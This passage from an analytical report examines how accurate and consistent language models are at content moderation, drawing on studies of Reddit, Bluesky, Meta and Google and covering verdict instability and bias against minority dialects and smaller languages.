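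Kumar and colleagues reviewed cases where GPT-3.5 disagreed with the volunteer moderators of a forum about world news. They sided with the model in 48% of the cases where it would have removed something the moderators left up, but in only 16% of the cases where it would have left up something the moderators removed. So a model that seems to remove too much may partly be catching violations that busy volunteers missed.

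A fair comparison between a model and human reviewers needs a third party to decide the right answers and score both against them. Google came close to this in a second pilot, in which a model highlighted suspicious words for reviewers and Google scored the results using its quality checks. With the highlights, the reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11. Since neither measure can exceed 100%, reviewers without the highlights caught at most 91% of violations, and at most 89% of the posts they flagged were violations. The reviewers had volunteered, and Google compared their results with their own work from the previous two weeks, so something other than the highlights may explain part of the gain.

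Whether the automated system or the paid moderators look better can also depend on which humans they are compared with. In the study of AOL's comment sections, Barnoy found that the system and the moderators agreed on six of the ten comments and disagreed on both examples of hate speech. The registered users matched the system in 65% of their verdicts and the moderators in 54%. In 35% of the cases where users wanted to keep a comment up, they said it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove.

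That result doesn't show that language models judge comments as the public would. The system combined several signals, including Perspective, to choose whether a comment appeared before or after a human checked it. It did not make final decisions, so if a moderator blocked a comment the system had published, neither decision was necessarily wrong.

Models do worse when human moderators disagree. Alipour and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini, on a balanced sample of 24,000 Reddit cases. They scored the models on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that moderators had decided without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had contradicted each other.

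Llama was barely better than a coin toss on the disputed cases. The researchers conclude that improving the models may not be enough, and suggest sending such cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. They may be right, but the test was harsh. The models saw the comment and the community's rules but not the thread, and their verdicts were scored against the last moderator's decision. When two moderators disagree, no model can reliably predict which will act last. The score of 0.61 on undisputed cases is more worrying, though these were fairly small models, and a stronger one with the full thread might do much better.

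### Meta's claim to beat human reviewers

Meta announced in March 2026 that, in early tests, its new systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while cutting the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. According to The Decoder, Meta later gave broader figures, saying that in tests since March its language models had made 13% fewer errors than humans and caught 10% more violations. In November, Harrison Dupré quoted Meta as attributing the same two figures to its "latest tests".

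Meta did not specify whether the model and the reviewers judged the same posts. If they did, the claim about solicitation implies that the reviewers missed at least half of the violations. If the model found more because it examined more posts, the doubling shows the benefit of scale and is little evidence about the model's judgement.

It also did not define "mistake", which could mean only wrongful removals or include missed violations. Nor is a fall in the error rate the same as a fall in the number of errors. Suppose that reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A model doubles the correct removals from 900 to 1,800 and cuts the share of removals that are wrong from 10% to 4%. It now removes 75 harmless posts, so the error rate has fallen by 60% but the number of wrongful removals has fallen by only 25%.

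Several other facts are missing:

- the base rate in the test
- the languages tested, since Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online but gives no accuracy for any of them
- the severity of the errors, because a wrongly removed joke and a missed threat to kill may each count as one mistake
- the source of the reference labels, and whether the people who set them could see the model's verdict
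- the reviewers on the losing side, who might have been experienced specialists or contractors working at speed

The labels matter even more because Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions, as heise reported. If Meta also scored the models against similar decisions, the models would have had an advantage over reviewers who had not studied such decisions.

The claimed average advantage of 13% is still plausible. It is modest, Google's pilot shows that human reviewers leave plenty of room for improvement, and Meta's models are several years newer than PaLM 2. However, the advantage could vary widely around that average.

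Meta's own employees give a different account. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 in which staff said layoffs had left moderation to "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds. They said the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. One said it had become much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could fix a complicated case. Earlier that year, an insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too thin for such a fast rollout.

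*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the news site bdnews24's summary of the Guardian report, cites counts from the monitoring group Repro Uncensored. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. But it counts only the cases it hears about, and it may have heard about more because it became better known. The counts also don't show how many takedowns were wrong, or whether a language model made them.

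Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone, that claims of political bias are baseless, and that people can appeal. It also cited the 13% and 10% figures. Separately, heise reported that staff had complained that Meta lacks adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected those complaints.

The employees are well placed to notice particular failures but not to estimate how common they are, and some may be worried about their jobs. Their complaints also concern two changes at once, since a mistake does more damage when fewer people are left to correct it. Meta can measure error rates but has published almost nothing about its methods. Both accounts could be accurate, as the invented figures below illustrate.

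| Reports | Number | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases in major languages | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 7,200 (8%) |
| Routine cases in smaller languages | 9,500 | 950 (10%) | 1,425 (15%) |
| Credible threats to life | 500 | 50 (10%) | 75 (15%) |
| All reports | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but speakers of smaller languages face 50% more mistakes than before, and the model misses 25 more threats to life. Those 25 cases barely change the overall figure, though they might matter more than all the others combined. A manager looking at the total would see an improvement even as an employee handling appeals in a smaller language saw the system get worse. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the figures for each category as well as the total.

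### The harms that models judge well and badly

Models are most reliable when the evidence is in the text and the rule is specific. This probably explains PaLM 2's 98% on election misinformation. Google's policy listed the kinds of false claim it banned, such as wrong information about when or how to vote, so the model mostly had to match a comment to the list. It sometimes flagged conspiracy theories that the policy did not cover.

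Spam and formatting rules should be similarly manageable, since human decisions about them seldom led to disputes in the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied. Software may also have an advantage when a violation shows up only in a combination of small signs. Meta gives the example of an account with a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. Each looks harmless to a reviewer, but Meta's system flagged the combination as a possible account theft.

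Sexual content seems easier to detect than to classify. On Bluesky, two of the models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* often agreed that a post needed an adult label but disagreed about whether to call it sexual or pornographic. The disagreement may not matter much to a user who only wants a warning on the post, but it could change the sanction on a platform that allows sexual posts but bans pornographic ones.

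Models do much worse when the meaning depends on tone or on who is speaking to whom. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 toxic comments that GPT-4 had missed and attributed 23% of the misses to sarcasm or humour. Of 100 comments it had wrongly flagged, about a third contained swearing, slurs or stereotypes that the model had taken at face value, including a slur used in a friendly way. GPT-3.5 made a related mistake on the world news forum, where it flagged as hate speech a comment that rebuked someone else's antisemitism. Acting on that flag would punish the person who objected to the abuse.

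Rudeness is hard for both models and people to judge. When one Bluesky model called a post rude and another called it safe, two researchers agreed on which verdict was better in only 40% of cases. A platform could reasonably let users choose how much rudeness they see, as Bluesky does with its labels, instead of treating either verdict as correct.

Threats and harassment combine several of these difficulties. The most serious harms may also be among the most disputed. In the Reddit logs, suicide accounted for about 1.5% of the contested cases and almost none of the uncontested ones.

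Serious harms are also rare, which makes accuracy hard to measure. If a model catches all 30 credible threats in a test set, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that the model misses fewer than 1%, a platform would have to test it on about 300 threats, and it would have to catch them all. The random Bluesky sample had about 27 violations of all kinds in total.

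## Does the same case get the same verdict twice?

Two equally accurate models can reach different verdicts on the same report. Suppose each model judges 10,000 reports and gets 1,000 wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 1,800 reports (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%), and if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 2,000 (20%). For every report they disagree on, the outcome depends on which model the platform uses.

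A verdict can also change when the platform runs the same model twice on the same case or rewords its policy. And two posts that differ only in the group they mention may get different verdicts.

### Running the same model again

A language model's answer depends partly on chance. The model scores each possible next word, and software divides those scores by a setting called temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws a word according to them. A lower temperature makes the top-scoring word more likely to be drawn. If "yes, this is a threat" scores 0.2 and "no" scores 0, the answer is yes 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the top-scoring answer instead of drawing one, so the answer is always yes.

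Repeat runs barely differ when the temperature is at or near zero. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets, always taking the top-scoring answer. The error rates were usually identical across three random seeds. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that when several models responded to 50 harmful texts three times each at a temperature of 0.01, the meaning of their responses did not change.

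Verdicts are less consistent at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The model's decision on whether to comply changed at least once for 32% of the requests. A second model classified the replies, and with a different classifier the figure was 27%. Refusing requests and judging reports are different tasks, but both require a model to decide whether some text is harmful.

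In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that task. About three tasks in ten got the same verdict every time, while for another 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Yagubyan deliberately made the test hard by using answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied at random, so some of the changes probably reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Harm reports are likely to show a similar pattern, with the verdict never changing in most cases and changing often in a minority of borderline ones.

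### Rewording the policy

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't keep verdicts consistent if somebody edits the prompt. In an experiment in *Policy-as-Prompt*, GPT-4o-mini applied several versions of one policy to playlist requests, some of them abusive. It was right 78.9% of the time with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% with a more concise version, but the two versions produced different verdicts on some of the same requests, which a manager comparing only the averages would have missed.

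Hu reworded the instructions for four small models and, separately, swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Each cell below shows the share of harmless items flagged, then the share of harmful items missed.

| Model | Test items | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alarming-sounding questions | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
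| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alarming-sounding questions | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday moral judgements | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Everyday moral judgements | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |

Swapping the letters turned OLMo from a model that missed most violations into one that flagged most harmless items, although the swap should make no difference. The shifts for Llama, Gemma and OLMo are among the largest Hu found, and Qwen's are among the smallest. When only the wording changed, models kept leaning towards the same kind of error, either false positives or false negatives, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

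Newer models appear steadier. In the Bluesky test in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same as the researchers added detail to the policy. That figure can hide large changes in what gets flagged, because most ordinary posts are harmless under any version of the policy. If a model flags 8% of posts under a short policy and 4% under a full one, 96% of its verdicts can stay the same even though it flags half as many posts. The added detail did roughly halve the share of random posts that some models flagged. Many of those changes were presumably right, since the extra text included exceptions and accuracy improved.

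People who build these systems notice the problem quickly. Grossman, Mensah and Stamos interviewed 16 students from a Stanford University course in which groups built moderation bots for the chat service Discord. The students were often impressed by the models' accuracy but found them unhelpfully sensitive to phrasing. One student concluded that a policy had to list every form of bullying or none, because a model given only some examples might enforce only those. The interviews do not show how often verdicts changed, but the students had little time and a limited budget, much as a small company would.

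Even the role a prompt assigns to a model can affect its verdicts. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four models 16 personality types and found that the choice of type affected which posts they labelled as hate speech. Platforms don't need to assign personality types, but many prompts start by telling the model what sort of assistant it is.

### Changing the model

An experiment by Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, closely matches the arithmetic at the start of this section. They trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model.

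The 35 versions were not unanimous on 34% of the test texts. That share would grow with more versions, so a better guide to what happens when a platform replaces one model with another is the average pair, which disagreed on 8.3% of texts. On a typical text where the versions disagreed, about five opposed the other 30. The models were small, single-purpose classifiers of an older kind, and several of the datasets were designed to be difficult. But the policy and the training data were the same for every version, so the disagreements came from chance alone.

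Systems from different companies diverge further. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Google's older classifier, Perspective. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with stock phrases. On the hateful sentences, Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.94 and Perspective gave 0.51.

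Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement, because each system has its own scale. OpenAI's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63. But differences in scale can't explain the disagreement over sentences that praised a group while using a slur for it. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise. A platform could defend either rule, but its users should know which one applies.

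Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so each had to rely on its own. A shared policy probably narrows the gap between models. Under Bluesky's full rules, two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached an agreement of 0.78 on the posts where they differed most, on a scale like that of Cohen's kappa. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, both flagged a post containing a crude sexual insult about Christ, but Gemma labelled it intolerance and Qwen labelled it rudeness. A platform might punish intolerance more severely.

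A new version from the same company can also change who is harmed by the errors. Hu tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and the later GPT-5.4 mini once each, on a set of items of which half were harmful, and found accuracies of 84.7% and 85.6%. The older model flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, while the newer flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. At the same rates, in a queue of 10,000 reports of which 5% are valid, the newer model would make about 920 wrongful findings instead of 540 and miss 97 violations instead of 125. It would therefore catch 28 more violations but make 380 more wrongful findings, despite its slightly higher accuracy on the balanced test.

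This kind of drift matters for Meta, which moved its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Users would have had no way to tell whether a verdict changed because of their post or the switch.

### The same sentence about another group

Fasching and Lelkes also varied the target while keeping the insult the same. Averaged over the seven systems, hateful sentences scored 0.82 when they concerned sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.56 for education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists.

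Some of this variation is defensible. Platforms' hate speech rules usually protect race and religion but not hobbies, so identical wording can rightly get different verdicts. A standard that varies from one protected group to another, or that nobody wrote down, is harder to defend. The score at which the general models called a sentence hateful also differed between groups. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians.

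Gomez and colleagues found that chance also falls unevenly. Their 35 versions gave conflicting verdicts on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts attacking women or men. In a second set of models, racist texts drew conflicting verdicts more than twice as often as sexist ones. Anyone who reports such abuse is more exposed to the accident of which version is running. (Both studies varied the group a text was about. Whether models also treat writers differently because of their dialect is a separate problem.)

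### Do people agree more often?

Human reviewers contradict each other too. In the Reddit logs described earlier, disputes among human moderators made up about 7% of all actions, but the true rate of disagreement may be higher because moderators rarely review each other's routine decisions. The two researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which people rating machine-written text had kappas between 0.3 and 0.6. The two OpenAI models in Yagubyan's test had a kappa of 0.51, within that range, and preferred the same answer on 76% of tasks.

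On subjective questions, two models may agree about as often as two people do, but they don't always disagree about the same texts as people. The versions trained by Gomez and colleagues conflicted most on texts that had divided human raters, but they also conflicted on texts about which the raters had been unanimous. On those texts, the choice of seed made the models' verdicts arbitrary in a way that the human verdicts were not.

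None of these studies showed the same reviewer a post twice, so they provide no human figure to compare with Yagubyan's reruns. A fair comparison is difficult because a person may remember the post. A platform could slip old cases back into reviewers' queues after a few months and count the changed verdicts.

### Which fixes work?

Setting the temperature to zero is easy and removes most of the variation between runs, though Yagubyan found that some remained. Small differences in how a company's servers process a request can still change a close decision. Zero temperature also hides how close a decision was. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of labelling patterns of thought, avoided the setting because identical answers don't show whether the text strongly supported the label. The comment in the earlier example, which the model would call a threat 55%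 of the time, gets the same "yes" as an explicit threat to kill.

Majority voting lets a platform see how the runs split. Yagubyan calculated that 11 runs were needed, on average, for the majority to match the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 for the most variable tasks. The extra runs multiply the cost, and they make a verdict more consistent even when it is wrong. If a model calls Jonas's invitation a threat in 80% of runs, a single run gets it wrong 80% of the time and a majority of 11 gets it wrong 99% of the time. Voting among separately trained models is more promising, because some of their errors should cancel out.

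Another way to make verdicts consistent is to decide new cases by precedent. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a system built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. One model turns each post into a structured description that keeps the suspicious phrases word for word. Software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 and counts the label of each close enough match as a vote. If no case is close enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff relabel the cases without changing the models.

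The same description should always get the same verdict, because no language model makes the final decision. Two wordings of the same threat could still produce different descriptions and so lead to different precedents. On posts stirring up hostility between men and women, the system's precision reached 86.8% and its recall 90.1% in its best categories, but these figures measure accuracy, not repeatability.

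A platform can also put precedents in the prompt. In the Bluesky test, giving Gemini 3.5 ten typical examples of each violation worked about as well as giving it the full written policy, but cost 2.7 times as much. Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review worked worse, because the models then flagged too many posts. This probably happened because nearly all of those examples were violations. Xiaohongshu's labels include "safe", so a harmless post can match a harmless precedent.

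A fixed test set shows when a model's verdicts have changed, though it doesn't make the model more consistent. Before every change of model or prompt, a platform can run the same items and measure both the average accuracy and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Hu's rankings were already stable with about 100 items from each dataset, although detecting a change in how a model handles rare threats would take many more. *Policy-as-Prompt* recommends testing several wordings of each policy and logging every edit with the reason for it. Without such a log, nobody could later work out why Jonas lost in March and another user won in April with the same comment.

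### One error everywhere

Suppose 1,000 cyclists post "Bring a helmet" and someone reports each comment. Human reviewers who misread it 10% of the time would wrongly punish 100 cyclists. A perfectly consistent model would punish all 1,000 or none. If the model misreads one harmless phrase in ten, it makes the same total number of errors as the reviewers over many phrases, but its errors are concentrated on the people who use the misread phrases.

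There are good reasons to prefer the model's errors to those of human reviewers. The model treats like cases alike, so users can learn what the rule is in practice. A thousand identical mistakes are also easier to notice than a hundred scattered ones, and one edit to the policy can correct them all. Retraining a workforce is slower, and reviewers' decisions will still vary from day to day. Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, reports a talk in which Dave Willner, former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, argued that human beings are "bad at content moderation".

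The argument against consistency is that it makes errors harder to escape. Someone wrongly judged by a careless reviewer can post again or appeal to another reviewer, but with a consistent model they lose every time. If several platforms run the same model, changing platform doesn't help either. If three independent systems are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance of losing a good case on all three is 0.1%, but it rises to 10% if all three use one model with that error rate. Gomez and colleagues borrow the phrase "algorithmic leviathan" for a system with this much control over what people may do.

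They also compare such a model to a judge who flips a coin. The comparison is imperfect because a model at zero temperature gives the same verdict each time it gets the same case. Chance affected the verdict only once, during training. That may be worse for the user, who sees a consistent and apparently principled decision and can't discover that an equally accurate version of the model would have decided the other way.

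Consistency is therefore worth having when someone other than the model looks for its mistakes and can correct them. The cyclists' thousand complaints only help if they reach a person who can change the policy. If the platform sends the complaints back to the same model, scattered human error would be better, because at least 900 of the cyclists would keep their comments.

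## Do models make more mistakes on minority dialects and smaller languages?

They usually do, though the kind of mistake varies. A model may remove harmless posts by a dialect's speakers or leave up abuse aimed at them. An overall accuracy score cannot show which is happening.

### How older classifiers learned the bias

The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use and that has its own consistent grammar. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets, about 125,000 in all, that were widely used to train hate speech classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled the tweets. In both collections, tweets with words typical of African American English were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

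The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. These are the results for the first.

| Dialect of tweet | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive | Offensive or hateful, but passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, probably because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so flagging nearly all of them produced a high score. But it wrongly flagged the dialect's speakers at five times the rate of other users. The true gap may be larger, because if the workers mislabelled a harmless tweet and the classifier repeated their mistake, the test counted its decision as correct.

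Sap and colleagues identified the dialect by its vocabulary, which includes some swear words, so the result could partly reflect swearing. But they found a similar pattern among people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was Black.

To test whether unfamiliarity with the dialect was to blame, researchers asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Without any information about dialect, workers judged that African American English tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the drop suggests that many had been reading the dialect as if it were rude standard English.

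### The same meaning in two dialects

Tweets by different groups may differ in content as well as dialect. A matched-guise test avoids this by expressing the same meaning in two dialects. Linguists developed the method for speech. They played listeners recordings in each dialect and asked what the speaker was like.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for language models. For example, they gave a model a sentence that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and then a version that began "I am so happy". They measured which adjectives the model associated with the speaker of each version, without ever mentioning race.

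GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked about African Americans directly, its top five adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Across the 12 models tested, neither greater size nor training on human feedback removed the hidden prejudice. In hypothetical cases, the models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes or sentence them to death.

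None of those tasks was moderation, but a model that associates a dialect with aggression may be more likely to misclassify a joke as a threat. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested a task closer to moderation. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether 20 short messages were toxic, in both standard and African American English. Eighteen of the models rated the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. With that gap, a model that flagged 10% of the standard English messages would flag about 19% of the African American English versions.

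The test does not show which verdicts were wrong, so the gap is not a false-positive rate. The sample is also small, at twenty pairs, and Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not match how people write. Still, the prejudice clearly persists in fairly recent models.

An earlier study, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), found smaller differences. It had three small models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten language groups. Accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on the standard variety by about 4 percentage points on average. But the difference may be small because the models did poorly overall. They matched human ratings only 49% of the time, and a model that guesses at random will do equally badly in every dialect. Most of the dialect text also came from translation software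 or other programs, which may have made it easier to rate than real speech.

### Reclaimed slurs and coded abuse

Many gay and transgender people use old slurs for themselves as a joke or a sign of pride, but the same sentence from an outsider can be abuse. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, 2024) built a test from 109 tweets by non-binary users, swapping different slurs into each one. Six transgender and non-binary people judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if a member of the group had written them, and 82.4% if an outsider had.

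Among posts by group members, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless posts. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing tweets that an older classifier had scored as highly toxic.

In some posts, wording such as "some of us" showed that the writer belonged to the group. GPT-3.5's precision on these posts was 5%, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models could not use such cues. That may be too harsh, because the published recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, which made low precision almost inevitable. The figures also imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless posts, which is still bad but better than its overall rate.

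When abuse contains no slurs, moderation systems tend to make the opposite error and miss it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services that companies offer to websites. On statements that express prejudice indirectly, Google's Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless items but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. On short posts with more explicit language, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of harmless items and missed 20.6% of hateful ones. Amazon's service followed the same pattern, wrongly flagging 7.2% and missing 51.9% on the indirect statements, compared with 44.2% and 20% on the short posts.

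The services relied heavily on group names. Replacing the name of a majority group with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "lucky" and "health" made the services more likely to pass a hateful statement. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, another Google service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

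The tests date from 2024 and covered specialised services rather than general models reading a platform's policy. Still, a site that relied on one of these services might remove a gay user's post about being gay and leave up a reply that insulted gay people without naming them.

### Arabic, Hindi and other languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both kinds of error in eleven languages. The harmless test sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for two guard models in five of the languages.

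| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Individual native speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the harmless and hateful sentences, so it was possible to judge them.

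Both guard models flagged few Hindi sentences, whether harmful or harmless. They flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language tested, so a table of false positives alone would wrongly suggest that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The Hindi sentences were written in Latin letters, as many people write the language informally.

A larger model also helped most in the best-served languages. Across nine of the languages, average AUROC rose from 0.65 with a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing.

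These models are far smaller than the leading general ones, and their developers built them to screen requests to chatbots, not posts about other people. The test sentences also came from templates. The absolute error rates may therefore be weak evidence about a large platform, but the gap between languages is harder to dismiss. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm detection, though they tested none of its products.

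In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), a much newer general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had a different problem, flagging too many comments as sexist. The study collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The model wrongly flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about the roles of men and women. Giving it the definition of sexism the native speakers had used reduced the problem but did not remove it. Small models trained on the native speakers' labels had similar overall scores but flagged too little, missing sexism that was implied or presented as praise.

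A platform that picked one of the models by overall score would, perhaps unknowingly, be choosing between silencing religious users and leaving women exposed to subtler abuse. All the models did worse on Egyptian Arabic, and neither the mix of comments nor the strength of the dialect fully explained why.

There is less evidence on African languages. Sabadin and colleagues describe AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 of them. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. They also note documented cases in poorer countries where moderation was absent and where content was wrongly removed because of keywords.

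### Where the errors come from

The most obvious cause is a shortage of training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. This is partly because developers filter out text that looks toxic or badly written, and their filters disproportionately discard the dialect. Later in training, the models that score a language model's answers also tend to give the dialect lower scores.

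Spelling adds to the problem. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The list of tokens comes mostly from common text, so a standard spelling may be a single token while a dialect spelling is split into several that rarely occur together. That probably makes the meaning harder for the model to recover, though the moderation studies above did not measure the effect separately.

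Translating a post into English first lets a platform use its best-tested model, but the translation can lose the meaning. A Levantine Arabic endearment literally means "may you bury me", and a model given only those English words might mistake affection for a sign of suicide risk. Translated training data has a related weakness. According to Sabadin and colleagues, developers of multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English examples. Models trained on these translations learn to recognize English abuse translated into Arabic, which may differ from how Arabic speakers insult each other.

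A policy can also favour one dialect without mentioning dialect. A rule against directing profanity at a person can penalise speakers of African American English, in which "his ass" can simply mean "him". Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, against 6% for "I saw him yesterday". A language model that applied the rule literally would also misjudge the first sentence.

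Better data will not help if outsiders label it. In a pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited people who lived in the right country and found that some of their judgements differed markedly from everyone else's. They then required each person to be a citizen who was born in the country and still lived there. Sabadin and colleagues describe research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Labels from a single panel can therefore train a model both to silence a group and to miss abuse against it.

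Finally, a model may not be able to tell from the text who wrote it. The people who judged Dorn's posts changed most of their verdicts when they imagined a different author, so no model could match both sets of verdicts from the text alone.

### What the 98% figure covers

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. It also says they can quickly adapt to slang, regional code words and the meanings of emoji. But the coverage figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a system covers a language if it accepts posts in that language and returns verdicts, even if many of those verdicts are wrong.

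The guard models Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were both close to guessing in Arabic and Hindi, although Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages and PolyGuard's 17 training languages include those two. Meta's models are presumably much stronger, but Meta has published no error rates by language.

The figure is also a share of people, so it can hide poor performance on some of the ways they write. A Hindi speaker may count as covered no matter how badly the system handles Hindi written in Latin letters. A bilingual person may count because of their English, even if the abuse they receive is in another language. The remaining 2% is roughly 100 million people.

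Meta's past moderation in South Asia has had gaps. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article critical of Meta from a network of digital rights groups, describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 advertisements containing anti-Muslim hate, in English and four Indian languages, and Meta approved 14. The article also cites a consultancy's finding that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala around the time of the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka. Neither case tested language models on user reports, but together they suggest that for some languages the alternative to a mediocre model may be almost no moderation.

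Error rates by language are informative only if the samples are large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 items in each would show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst by chance. Reliably detecting a language with an error rate 5 points higher takes about 800 items per language. Testing 100 languages for both kinds of error would therefore take 160,000 labelled posts, which is a lot for a university but not for Meta.

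### Remedies and their costs

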